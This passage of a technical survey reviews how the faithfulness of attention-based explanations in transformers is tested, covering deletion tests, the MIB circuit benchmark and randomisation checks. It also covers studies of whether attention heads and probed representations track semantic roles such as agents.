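The simple model did better with the original weights than with any it could learn by itself, so the original weights do contain some information about which words matter. It did worse with the alternative weights than with equal weights on both sets of reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation, but that anyone looking for the one faithful explanation should be cautious.

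Neither study tested a model with several attention layers. In a transformer, changing the weights in one layer also changes the queries and keys in the next, so one can't swap a whole stack of attention patterns as freely as a single one. The most useful result for transformers may be a side experiment by Jain and Wallace. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that kept each word separate, the correlation between attention weights and the effect of leaving words out rose by about 0.375 on average. The correlation with gradients also rose, to between 0.50 and 0.79, but their gradient calculation held the attention weights fixed, which makes some agreement automatic. Attention weights were therefore a much better guide to important words when the words' vectors had not yet mixed. Transformers mix these vectors at every layer, so the dispute gives a reason to track attention flow but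 doesn't show whether any particular method tracks it correctly.

### Agreement with gradients or blanked-out words

The quickest test of a flow map is to correlate its scores with gradients or with the effect of blanking out each word, as Abnar and Zuidema did for rollout, with mixed results. A high correlation shows that the two methods rank the words similarly, but it will also be high if both are wrong in the same way.

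Jain and Wallace say that gradients are not the ground truth. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a related objection by Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers worry about whether attention is faithful when other measures of importance already exist. If gradients are good enough to be the standard, researchers could just use them. The reason to track flow anyway is that a map of which position draws on which contains more than a ranking of input words. But this also means that correlation with gradients tests only a small part of the map.

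Blanking out words one at a time has a different weakness, because it can miss words that have the same effect. If either adjective in "a terrible, awful film" is enough for a negative rating, removing just one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the same problem for attention heads. If two heads do the same job, removing one has little effect, even though removing both may have a large one.

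Statistical significance can also mislead, because even a weak correlation can be significant in a long text. For long film reviews, Jain and Wallace found an average correlation between attention and gradients of about 0.44, and it was significant in every review. For single sentences from reviews, the average was almost as high, at about 0.35, but the correlation was significant in only half of them.

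### Deleting words in order of importance

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring words or image patches first and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. The usual summary is the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. If a model starts at 90% confidence in its prediction, and removing three words one at a time lowers this to 30%, 20% and 10%, the area is 0.33. If another map's order gives 85%, 40% and 10%, the area is 0.58, so the first map's order removes the important words sooner. An insertion test starts with an empty input and adds the highest-scoring parts first, so a higher area is better.

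Serrano and Smith used a version of this test in the 2019 dispute over attention. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), they removed words until the model's decision changed, and found that attention multiplied by its gradient ranked words better than attention alone.

A good deletion score shows that the model's confidence depends on the parts that the map ranks highest. However, removing words creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Without "key", "the key to the cabinets" becomes "the to the cabinets", and the model's confidence may fall because the phrase is broken. If every deletion lowers confidence in this way, deleting words in a random order will score nearly as well as following the map's order.

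Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured this effect in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using breast MRI scans that a transformer classified as malignant, benign or no lesion. They removed patches by painting them black or white, filling them with the darkest value in the image, or blocking all attention to them. The table gives the deletion areas for a random order and two gradient-based methods. Grad-CAM weights a late layer's features by their gradients, and gradient rollout adds gradients to ordinary rollout.

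| | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

With black patches, choosing at random was almost as good as using either method. Blocking attention separated them clearly, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled choice because it removes a patch without replacing it. It isn't perfect, since a model trained only on whole images has never processed one with patches missing.

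Ordinary rollout scored 0.413 with attention blocked, which is clearly better than random but no better than the last layer's attention alone (0.407). Poolpol and colleagues also averaged the gradient rollout maps over all three classes, to remove the advantage of being given the class to explain. Gradient rollout's area then rose from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as ordinary rollout. Most of the benefit of adding gradients therefore seems to come from being given the class, not from following the flow more accurately. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking may differ for stronger models.

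Another comparison fits this explanation. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removed image patches one at a time, first from most to least important, then in reverse, and subtracted the area under the first curve from the area under the second. A higher score is better. On ImageNet photographs, rollout scored 0.27 and layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.34. On a two-class test set, where it matters more which class a patch supports, they scored 0.15 and 0.40.

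One way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to retrain the model on inputs with the top-ranked parts deleted. If the retrained model does much worse, those parts contained information it needed. Hooker and colleagues proposed this test and, according to Poolpol and colleagues, found several attribution methods close to random. But the retrained model may rely on evidence that the original ignored.

### The 2026 audit of vision models

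*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* shows how much rollout's score can depend on the test. Its main data are maps of silicon wafers, which mark each chip as working or defective. Four models learned to recognise defect patterns in these maps. The audit used rollout for a small vision transformer and Grad-CAM for the other three models. Those were two convolutional networks and Swin, a transformer that lacks the single classification token rollout needs.

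Over three training runs, rollout's deletion area was 0.211, less than half of any Grad-CAM result (0.432 to 0.525). These tests replaced deleted pixels with zeros, the value that marks the background around a wafer. The audit repeated the test with blurred pixels for one run of each model, and also tried photographs of manufactured objects, some with defects. The last column shows the overlap between the highlighted area and the real defect, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

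| Model and method | Wafers, zeros | Wafers, blur | Objects, deletion | Objects, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.770 | 0.244 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.509 | 0.102 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.413 | 0.133 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.671 | 0.141 |

With blurring, rollout fell from first place to third. The paper suggests that a small cluster of defects stays recognisable to the model after blurring, so the test penalises maps that highlight small spots. On the photographs, rollout had the worst deletion score, meaning its ranking of the pixels matched the model's behaviour least. But it also had the best overlap with the real defects, so an engineer who judged the maps by eye would probably have trusted it most.

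Each model came with its own method, so these scores can't separate the effect of the model from that of the method. The audit therefore also ran RISE on every model. RISE covers random parts of an image thousands of times and records how the output changes. On wafers, the four models' deletion areas under RISE were all between 0.091 and 0.130, so the large gap under the original methods came mainly from the methods. RISE also beat rollout on the same transformer, with 0.093 against 0.221, but the comparison favours RISE because it finds important pixels by covering them, much as the deletion test does.

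Nishankar and colleagues found a similar gap between appearance and accuracy. On three of their models, the highest point of every Grad-CAM map was inside the box around the object, but only 51% to 60% of the maps' total weight was on the object itself. Rankings of methods by this box test also carried over poorly between models, with an average correlation of 0.35 among eight models, so a method that does well on one model still has to be tested on others.

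### Known and planted circuits

The tests described so far don't compare the map with a known correct answer. For a few tasks, researchers can compare it with a circuit that others have already found, such as the one for IOI, the task about Mary and John. That circuit may be incomplete, though, so a method can score worse for finding something real that earlier work missed. Researchers can also train a model to use a chosen circuit. The correct answer is then known for certain, but the circuit may not resemble what models learn by themselves.

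Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, use both a planted circuit and ordinary models. Their tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions. To score a circuit $C$, they replace everything outside it with activations from a contrasting prompt and calculate

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

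where $N$ is the full model, $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced, and $m$ is the gap between the logits of the right answer and the contrasting prompt's answer. If the gap is 3 for the full model, −1 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, then $f$ is 3/4.

Since larger circuits nearly always do better, the benchmark repeats this for circuits that keep from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The CMD measure averages the distance between $f$ and 1 over these sizes, so 0 means the circuits match the full model. The CPR measure averages $f$ itself, so it is higher for circuits that favour the right answer. For the planted circuit, the benchmark reports how reliably a method scores the circuit's edges above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives this score first, then CMD.

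| | Planted circuit | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen 2.5, IOI | Llama 3.1, IOI | Llama 3.1, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |

EAP-IG, the version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients, was best overall. Information flow routes beat random scores in eight of the eleven combinations of model and task, sometimes only just, and did worse than random for Llama on IOI. Yet they found the planted circuit as well as EAP-IG did. The routes probably scored poorly partly because they include components that work on every prompt, which don't improve the score on the replacement test. The test also gives the patching methods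 an advantage, because it replaces activations in the same way they do when they search. A low CMD shows that a circuit reproduces the difference between two prompts, so the result depends on the choice of the second prompt, as it always does with patching.

Patching every edge did worse than chance on the planted circuit, even though it should be the most accurate method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because the method is slow. They add that measuring edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed together.

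*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries to the benchmark. Averaging the scores of several methods raised CPR for GPT-2 on IOI from 1.85 to 2.43. A value above 1 means that the circuits preferred the right answer more strongly than the full model did, so CPR doesn't measure whether a circuit is a faithful copy. Another team rescored the edges on different samples of prompts and dropped those that helped on some samples and hurt on others. Its circuits had some of the best CMD scores, but their score on multiple-choice questions with Llama was much worse than EAP-IG's (0.45 against 0.14). The method closest to flow tracking scores whole paths from input to output. Its CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 on IOI but 0.57 for Qwen.

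The benchmark's other half tests whether researchers can find a particular piece of information inside a vector. For example, a model may add 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If researchers replace the part of the vector that holds the carry with the same part from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the answer should change from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1, the best method was trained to locate the carry from examples, and it produced this kind of change 65% of the time in its best layer. Features from sparse autoencoders were generally no better than the individual numbers in the vector. A method may therefore locate the right connections without identifying what information passes along them.

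### Randomised weights and inputs

Another check is to damage the model, for example by replacing its weights with random numbers, and see whether the map changes. If the map looks the same, it can't be showing what the model learned. According to Poolpol and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some maps of images hardly depend on the model's parameters or on the labels it learned from.

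Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a method that produced random maps would also pass. A map that changes only partly hasn't necessarily failed. Even in an untrained decoder, the first and last positions have more influence than the middle, and a faithful map should show this. Stability tests have the opposite weakness, because a map that never changed would get a perfect score. Rollout's nearly flat image maps did best on these tests.

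In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) set out to find attention heads that link a word to its category, such as "Labradoodle" to "dog". The attention maps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions. They also report that by the middle layers, a position's vector had become much less similar to its original word. They conclude that people find relations in attention maps that the model's representations no longer support.

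The attention part of the paper contains no numbers. Abdelhalim and colleagues don't say how they judged whether a map looked structured, how similar the maps were before and after the damage, how much noise they added or how many sentences they used. They don't list the models they tested, although an example figure shows BERT. Without these details, the result is hard to interpret. A head that always attends to the previous word would produce a tidy pattern even for shuffled text, and the map would accurately record what the head does. The experiment is still a good warning against judging maps by eye.

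The paper does give numbers for a second experiment, which predicted people's descriptions of concepts from word embeddings. Replacing each concept's category with a random one lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23 on one dataset, so the score is weak evidence that the embeddings contain the right categories. Shuffling all the descriptions lowered it to 0.10. The paper calls the shuffled scores nearly the same as the originals, but 0.10 is less than half of 0.25. It is still well above the 0.01 for fully random descriptions.

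The attention result doesn't extend to methods that use interventions. Abdelhalim and colleagues changed the inputs and looked at the maps, but they didn't measure whether blocking a link changed the model's output. Path patching and the circuit benchmark do measure this, and they don't assume that a position keeps representing its original word. Rollout and ALTI don't need that assumption either, because they were designed to account for mixing, but their maps can look just as convincing when they are wrong. An intervention can show that a link between "delivered" and "truck" affects the prediction, but not that the link represents an instrument, because blocking it could change the output even if the model had only recorded that the two words often occur together.

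## Do attention heads follow semantic roles?

If one attention head always linked verbs to their agents and another always linked verbs to their instruments, each link in a map of attention flow could simply take the label of its head. Researchers have searched for such heads since 2019. They have found several heads that match grammatical relations well, but much weaker evidence for heads that follow semantic roles.

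### Matching a head to a relation

The usual test uses sentences in which annotators have marked pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object. Researchers measure how much attention weight a head assigns from one word in each pair to the other. They need to compare the result with a baseline that accounts for distance, because related words tend to be close together, and a head that always attends to the next word will match many pairs by chance.

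Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran this test on the 144 heads of BERT-base, using newspaper text annotated for grammar. For each word, they took the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's prediction. Their baseline picked the word at a fixed distance, using the distance that worked best for each relation.

In the courier sentence, "courier" comes one place before "delivered" and "package" comes two places after it, so a head that always attended one place ahead would link "courier" to the verb, and one that always attended two places back would link "package" to it. The same fixed distances also worked best for subjects and objects in the newspaper text. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

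| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct object to verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Subject to verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Passive "was" to verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Determiner to noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The 70.4% for modifying nouns is no better than the baseline. The head for direct objects clearly does more than select a word at a fixed distance. But the best head for subjects, the relation closest to agents, beats the baseline by only 13 points.

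Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, likewise found heads that tracked single relations, but none that handled grammar as a whole much better than a trivial baseline. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the attention weights of all the heads together, with some information about the words, and it found the right grammatical parent for 77% of words. The attention patterns therefore contain a good deal of grammatical information, spread over many heads.

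Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, used a different score on GPT-2 Small. They measured the share of a head's attention that falls on grammatically related pairs:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum \alpha_{i,j}\,\text{dep}(i,j)}{\sum \alpha_{i,j}}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the weight from position $i$ to position $j$, $\text{dep}(i,j)$ is 1 if the two words are related and 0 if not, and both sums run over all the sentences. Vig and Belinkov left out attention to the first token, which took 57% of the total. Alignment was highest in the middle layers, but the best head, with a score of 0.42, attended to the previous token. Neighbouring tokens in their Wikipedia sentences were related 42% of the time, so the head got its score without responding to grammar. They could tell because they also measured how much each head's pattern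 changed from text to text, and this head scored 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The choice of sentences also matters. The survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) cites a study of subject–verb agreement in which BERT's attention weights between the related words were close to what uniform attention would give.

### Subjects or agents?

Most subjects of active verbs are agents, so a head that follows subjects may only seem to follow agents. The table shows where a head would attend from "delivered" under each of four simple rules.

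| Rule | The courier delivered the package. | The package was delivered by the courier. | It was the package that the courier delivered. | The courier from Leeds delivered the package. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | courier | courier | courier | courier |
| Subject | courier | package | courier | courier |
| First noun | courier | package | package | courier |
| Nearest noun before the verb | courier | package | courier | Leeds |

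All four rules give the same answer for the plain active sentence, and only the passive separates agents from subjects. In a decoder, the researcher has to measure the passive's link from "courier" back to "delivered" because the verb comes first.

A head could find the agent in both active and passive sentences without tracking semantic roles, if it attended to the noun after "by" when there is one and to the subject otherwise. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, ruled this out by using many more structures. They wrote 12 versions of sentences such as "The man gave the woman the milk", including "The woman was given the milk by the man" and "It was the milk that the man gave the woman". Each version appeared with the man and the woman in both roles, and they did this for 50 sets of words, which made 1,200 sentences. Either person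 could plausibly do the giving, so world knowledge could not identify the giver.

For each of BERT's 144 heads, Denning and colleagues recorded ten attention weights between the verb and the nouns. They trained a classifier to use the weights from two sentences to decide whether the same person was the agent in both. They trained it on ten of the twelve sentence structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible test pairs.

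Some heads captured the roles regardless of sentence structure. This is better evidence for roles than any match with subjects, because no single rule about word order or "by" works for all 12 structures. But the classifier combined 20 weights, so its success doesn't mean any head attends from verbs to agents. A classifier can also pick up patterns the model never uses. In the same study, the models' hidden vectors showed little sign of roles.

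A head may attend to the right words without improving the model's prediction. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, compared phrases such as "which customer the waitress served" with "which waitress the customer served". The second describes a much less likely event, but GPT-2 Small's surprisal at "served" was no higher in that phrase. After examining attention from the verb, Lee and colleagues concluded that such weak performance doesn't necessarily mean that the models misidentify the roles. However, the agent in both phrases is also the subject and the noun just before the verb, so these phrases can't show whether a head is tracking semantic role, grammatical role or position.

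Their other materials include a pair that would be more useful here, "The hearty meal was devoured" and "The hearty meal was devouring". The subject is the same word in the same place, but its role changes from patient to agent. A head that followed agents should attend differently in the two sentences.

### FrameNet relations in BERT

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) made the first direct search for semantic roles in attention heads, in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*. They used example sentences from FrameNet, the database that organises roles by type of event, and looked at the links between the word that evokes a frame and the frame's core participants. They kept only sentences of up to 12 tokens, because longer ones were more likely to contain other events that the annotators hadn't marked. They also dropped sentences in which the linked words were less than two tokens apart,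 so that heads attending to neighbouring words would not score well. This left 473 sentences.

Each head's score was the highest attention weight between the linked words in a sentence, averaged over all the sentences. Two heads stood out, with scores of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both gave a high weight to "he" when processing "agitated".

Kovaleva and colleagues call this limited evidence, and it may be weaker than it looks. They point out that both values are above the 99th percentile for all heads, but if that percentile was calculated from the 144 averages, one or two heads would be above it whatever the model had learned. Excluding neighbouring words only partly controls for distance, since a head that always attended two places back could still score well. The test also pooled all the core roles, so it can't show whether either head treated a Buyer differently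 from the Goods.

They then disabled heads one at a time by making each spread its attention evenly over the sentence. Disabling either of the two heads did not reduce accuracy on any of the tasks they tried, which included judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases. This suggests that BERT didn't need them for those tasks. The two heads may still be useful, because a model can often judge whether a review is positive without knowing who did what to whom, and other heads may carry the same information. Disabling some heads raised accuracy by up to 1.2 points.

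### Heads that prefer plausible nouns

An attention head might link a verb to a noun because the two make a plausible pair, regardless of the noun's role in the sentence. Ryu (2023), in *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such heads in GPT-2 Small. The test sentences contained phrases such as "the plate that the butler with the cup accidentally shattered". Other versions replaced "plate" with "letter", "cup" with "tie", or both. A letter, unlike a plate, can't shatter. The cup or tie is a distractor because it takes no part in the shattering.

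Ryu counted how often each head gave more attention weight from "shattered" to the plausible noun than to the implausible one. The paper reports that 18 heads did so more than 70% of the time for both the real object and the distractor, though its printed list has 19. Two reached 95%. The heads were scattered from the first layer to the eleventh.

To test whether the heads mattered, Ryu removed them and measured the surprisal of the verb, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. A one-bit increase means the word's probability has halved. The table gives the estimated increase when an implausible noun replaces a plausible one.

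| Heads removed | Object of the verb | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 1.57 |
| The 18 plausibility heads | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 18 random heads, average of 100 sets | 2.40 | 1.70 |
| Only head 10 of layer 0 | 1.29 | 1.40 |

Without the 18 heads, neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Removing 18 random heads halved the effect for objects but left it significant. However, one of the plausibility heads, head 10 of layer 0, accounts for most of the drop, which weakens the evidence that these heads do what their attention suggests. It was not among the best at picking the plausible noun, and removing it damaged the model in general. Average surprisal on a Hans Christian Andersen story rose from 5.47 to 7.27 without it, while removing almost any other head changed it by less than 0.1. A random set of 18 heads would include this head only one time in eight, so a fairer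 control would have removed it every time.

Even without this problem, the experiment would test word pairs rather than roles. To qualify, a head had to prefer "cup" to "tie" even though the butler shattered neither. Such a head would probably link "delivered" to "truck" whether the courier used the truck or the truck merely belonged to the office.

### Semantic induction heads

All of these tests measure where a head attends. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) also measured what the head adds to the prediction when it attends there. Ordinary induction heads attend to an earlier word and make the model more likely to repeat it. Ren and colleagues looked for heads that attend to one word and promote a different word related to it. Such a head might attend to "delivered" and promote its subject, "courier".

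They first check that the head gives the word at least 2.2 times as much weight as any other. They then calculate the probabilities $p$ that the head's output alone would give to the words so far, and compute a relation index for the related word $o$:

$$a = \frac{q_o}{\sum_k q_k}, \qquad q_k = \max(0,\ p_k - \bar{p})$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of the words so far. Suppose the head gives "courier" a probability of 0.5 and three other words 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.25, so "courier" is above it by 0.25 and one other word by 0.05. The index is 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. (As printed, the paper's formula applies the head's output-value matrix to the current position instead of the attended one. This is probably a slip, because otherwise the index wouldn't measure what the head copies.)

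In InternLM2-1.8B, a decoder with 384 heads, the best average indexes for subjects and objects were close to 0.3, compared with less than 0.1 when the researchers used an arbitrary word as the related one. About ten heads stood out for objects, and more were involved for subjects. Ren and colleagues also tested seven relations between things mentioned in research abstracts, including "part of", "used for" and "compare". They replaced the names of these things with single letters so that heads couldn't rely on learned associations between the names. Each relation had between 5 and 15 heads, some of them shared with other relations.

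None of these is quite a semantic role. "Used for" resembles the instrument role, but it describes a lasting relation between two things, while an instrument belongs to a particular event. Subjects and objects are grammatical roles, and the study didn't use passive sentences to separate them from agents and patients.

The paper also connects these heads to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In a model the team trained, some of the heads' indexes began to rise after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, around when the model began to find the rule behind such examples. Ren and colleagues infer that the heads play a crucial part in this ability. But many things change at once in early training, and the team did not remove the heads to see whether the ability disappeared.

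### Training heads to follow structure

One can train a model to have specialised heads instead of searching for them. Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018), in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, built a model that assigns PropBank roles. They trained one of its heads to attend from each word to its grammatical parent, so "package" should attend to "delivered". The head's weight from word $t$ to word $q$ serves as the probability that $q$ is the parent of $t$, and the training loss penalises wrong parents. The other heads have no prescribed attention targets. After the encoder's last layer, a separate step compares each verb with each word and assigns the roles.

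The parse is a set of attention weights, so a user can replace it at test time with a better parser's output without retraining the model. The table gives F1 scores for role labelling, where 100 is perfect, on the *Wall Street Journal* and on a different collection of texts.

| | Newspaper | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| No grammar head | 83.72 | 71.51 |
| Grammar head, its own parse | 83.61 | 71.91 |
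| Grammar head, parse from a stronger parser | 84.99 | 74.66 |

Training the head made almost no difference by itself, and the gain came from the better parse. With more advanced word vectors as input, however, the head's own parse did help, by 0.5 points on newspaper text and 1.7 on the other texts. A perfect parse raised the score on the newspaper development set from 82.24 to 86.81, so grammar contains information that the model lacked. Many of the errors it fixed were about where a phrase begins and ends. Even then, about half of the remaining errors that required splitting or merging phrases involved prepositional phrases, the same construction that makes "the office with the truck" ambiguous.

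*Multi-Head Self-Attention with Role-Guided Masks* (Wang, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) uses "role" to mean the job of an attention head, not a semantic role. The method restricts five heads in each layer to certain positions. One head may attend only to rare words and another only to punctuation and separators. A third follows grammatical links in general, a fourth follows only major ones such as subjects and objects, and the fifth attends only to neighbouring words. The remaining heads are unrestricted.

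Accuracy rose on all six text-classification datasets, for example from 77.7% to 80.0% on film reviews. In English-to-German translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 34.3 to 38.8. Removing the mask for major grammatical relations reduced classification accuracy more than removing any of the other four masks. The masks use grammatical information that an ordinary transformer doesn't receive, so part of the gain may come from that information rather than from dividing the work among heads.

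Neither method assigns a head to agents or instruments. Both show that a researcher can fix what a head attends to instead of having to infer it. But this is little help in understanding models trained without such restrictions, and the unrestricted heads in both designs are as hard to label as any others.

### One head, many jobs

The main objection to labelling heads is that most of them seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated things. A matching test can easily miss this because it covers only the annotated pairs. A head might link every annotated verb to its agent even if most of its attention goes to something else.

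Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated that at least 90% of GPT-2 Small's heads are polysemantic. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer, with the outputs of its 12 heads joined into one long vector. Each feature in the autoencoder's dictionary is then a direction with 12 pieces, one for each head. To calculate how much of feature $i$ belongs to head $k$, they divided the length of that head's piece by the total length of all the pieces:

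$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If a feature has a piece of length 0.6 for one head and pieces of 0.3 and 0.1 for two others, the first head's share of the feature is 60%. For each of the 144 heads, one of the researchers inspected the ten features in which that head had its highest shares. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. The other 130 are about 90% of the total.

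The team checked one case without the autoencoder. The features for head 2 in layer 10 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and also helps complete web addresses. They wrote test texts for each task and removed the layer's heads one at a time. Removing head 2 hurt performance the most on both tasks.

The 90% is still a rough figure. It depends on one person's view of which features are related, and about a fifth of the sampled features had no clear interpretation. The method could also split one general job into many narrow features. If a head copied agents, its top features might concern couriers, chefs and lawyers, and an inspector could easily miss that these were all agents. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed single-job heads for reasons like this.

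Like the ACC++ results, their results on the IOI task show that the heads that find the recipient's name rely largely on word order. The signal that guides these heads depends on whether the repeated name came before or after "and" in "John and Mary". When the team patched in activations from prompts with different names and different distances between them, but the same order, the model retained 93% of its preference for the right name. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

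Luger and colleagues built their 2026 tool, HeadVis, to show what an attention head does across a broad sample of text. They found that this rarely matches what the head does on one chosen task. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had identified a head that helps measure the length of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Using HeadVis, the team found that the same head also links the pieces of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret", and the two parts of a year, such as "776" to "1" in 1776. The three behaviours formed separate clusters when the team plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs. Unexpectedly, the head linked the parts of a year strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

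Other heads have one job that is more general than it first appears. In a poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It copies the same thing as an ordinary induction head. The only difference is that it finds where to attend by matching the sound of the word instead of the word itself.

The head that picks the answer to multiple-choice questions was harder to classify. None of the texts on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. It seems to find whatever the model has marked as relevant and copy it when the model is about to mention it, for example in a dialogue or when labelling the sentiment of a text. Different features were active in each case, which would normally suggest that the head does several jobs. But its key matrix mapped features that were almost unrelated in the residual stream to nearly the same direction, so the head treats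 them alike.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head does a single job, but they aren't fully convinced. They have checked only a handful of examples, and they haven't yet described the job precisely enough to test the description on the rest. A head for agents would probably look like this one, with different features for different verbs and a shared pattern visible only in the head's own matrices.

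## Which parts of a model carry semantic roles, and does the model use them?

Even if no single attention head follows agents, a model could record who did what in the vectors of its residual stream. Researchers usually look for such a record with a probe, a small classifier they train on the model's internal vectors while leaving the model unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector by a learned weight, adds up the results, and outputs "agent" if the total is above a threshold. If the probe is correct on sentences outside its training set, the vectors contain information that separates agents from other participants.

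The model may never use the role information that a probe finds. Suppose the second number in a vector is 1 when the courier is the agent and −1 when the courier is the patient, but no later layer uses that number. A probe would identify the courier's role with 100% accuracy, yet flipping the number's sign would leave the model's output unchanged.

A probe can also label roles correctly when the model's vectors contain no information about roles. In "The chef chopped the onion", it can identify the agent from the meanings of the words alone, because onions can't chop. Tenney and colleagues reported in 2019 that language models' vectors contain role information, and Conia and Navigli probed pretrained models for predicate–argument structure in 2022. Denning and colleagues point out that tests like Tenney's often use ordinary text, which probably contains few sentences where the meanings of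 the words don't reveal the roles.

Denning and colleagues wrote 94 sentences in which either person could be the agent, such as "The lawyer saved the author". They compared each sentence with its passive version, which keeps the roles but changes the grammar, and with a version that swaps the two people ("The author saved the lawyer"), which keeps the grammar but reverses the roles. In BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, the similarity between sentence vectors reflected grammar rather than roles, unlike people's judgments of the same pairs. Overall similarity could hide a small role signal, but the team also found little role information in any subset of the vectors' dimensions.

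### What pretraining contributes

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) asked how much a model learns about semantic roles just from predicting the next word. They trained four small decoders, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters outside the embeddings, on Wikipedia text. They gave each model a question and a sentence, such as "Who took a walk?" and "The dog took a long walk in the park", and trained a linear output layer to mark where the answer begins and ends. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

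| | 0.4M | 3.2M | 19M | 57M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers, frozen | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Pretrained layers, frozen | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Pretrained layers, fine-tuned | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

Pretraining adds 12 to 19 points when the layers stay frozen. But in all three conditions, Griffiths and Musolesi also trained the token embeddings on the task, because the models had never learned to treat the marker between the question and the sentence as a separator. When they froze every embedding except the one for this marker, most of the advantage disappeared. Pretraining then changed the score by −0.5, 0.5, 2.7 and 3.6 points, from the smallest model to the largest, and only the last two differences were statistically significant.

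The paper therefore distinguishes information that a probe can decode from information that pretraining has stored in the transformer layers. The stricter test finds only a little stored information, though it may underestimate the smallest models, which had to adapt to the task through a single token. The scores may also partly reflect word types instead of roles, since the answer to "who" is usually a person and the answer to "where" is usually a place.

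Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for neurons in the feed-forward blocks that respond to particular roles. They set the selected neurons to zero, up to 20 per layer, and measured the model's score on questions about the corresponding role. After zeroing the neurons, they fine-tuned their own models but not GPT-2 or Pythia, a family of open decoders. The table gives the change in the agent score, in points, after zeroing agent neurons.

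| Model | Change | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Own model, 0.4M | −2.9 | 1 |
| Own model, 3.2M | −1.9 | 1 |
| Own model, 19M | +1.9 | 1 |
| Own model, 57M | +14.4 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Small, 124M | −9.4 | 5 |
| GPT-2 Medium, 355M | −0.8 | 5 |
| Pythia-70M | −8.3 | 5 |
| Pythia-160M | −1.5 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | +0.5 | 5 |

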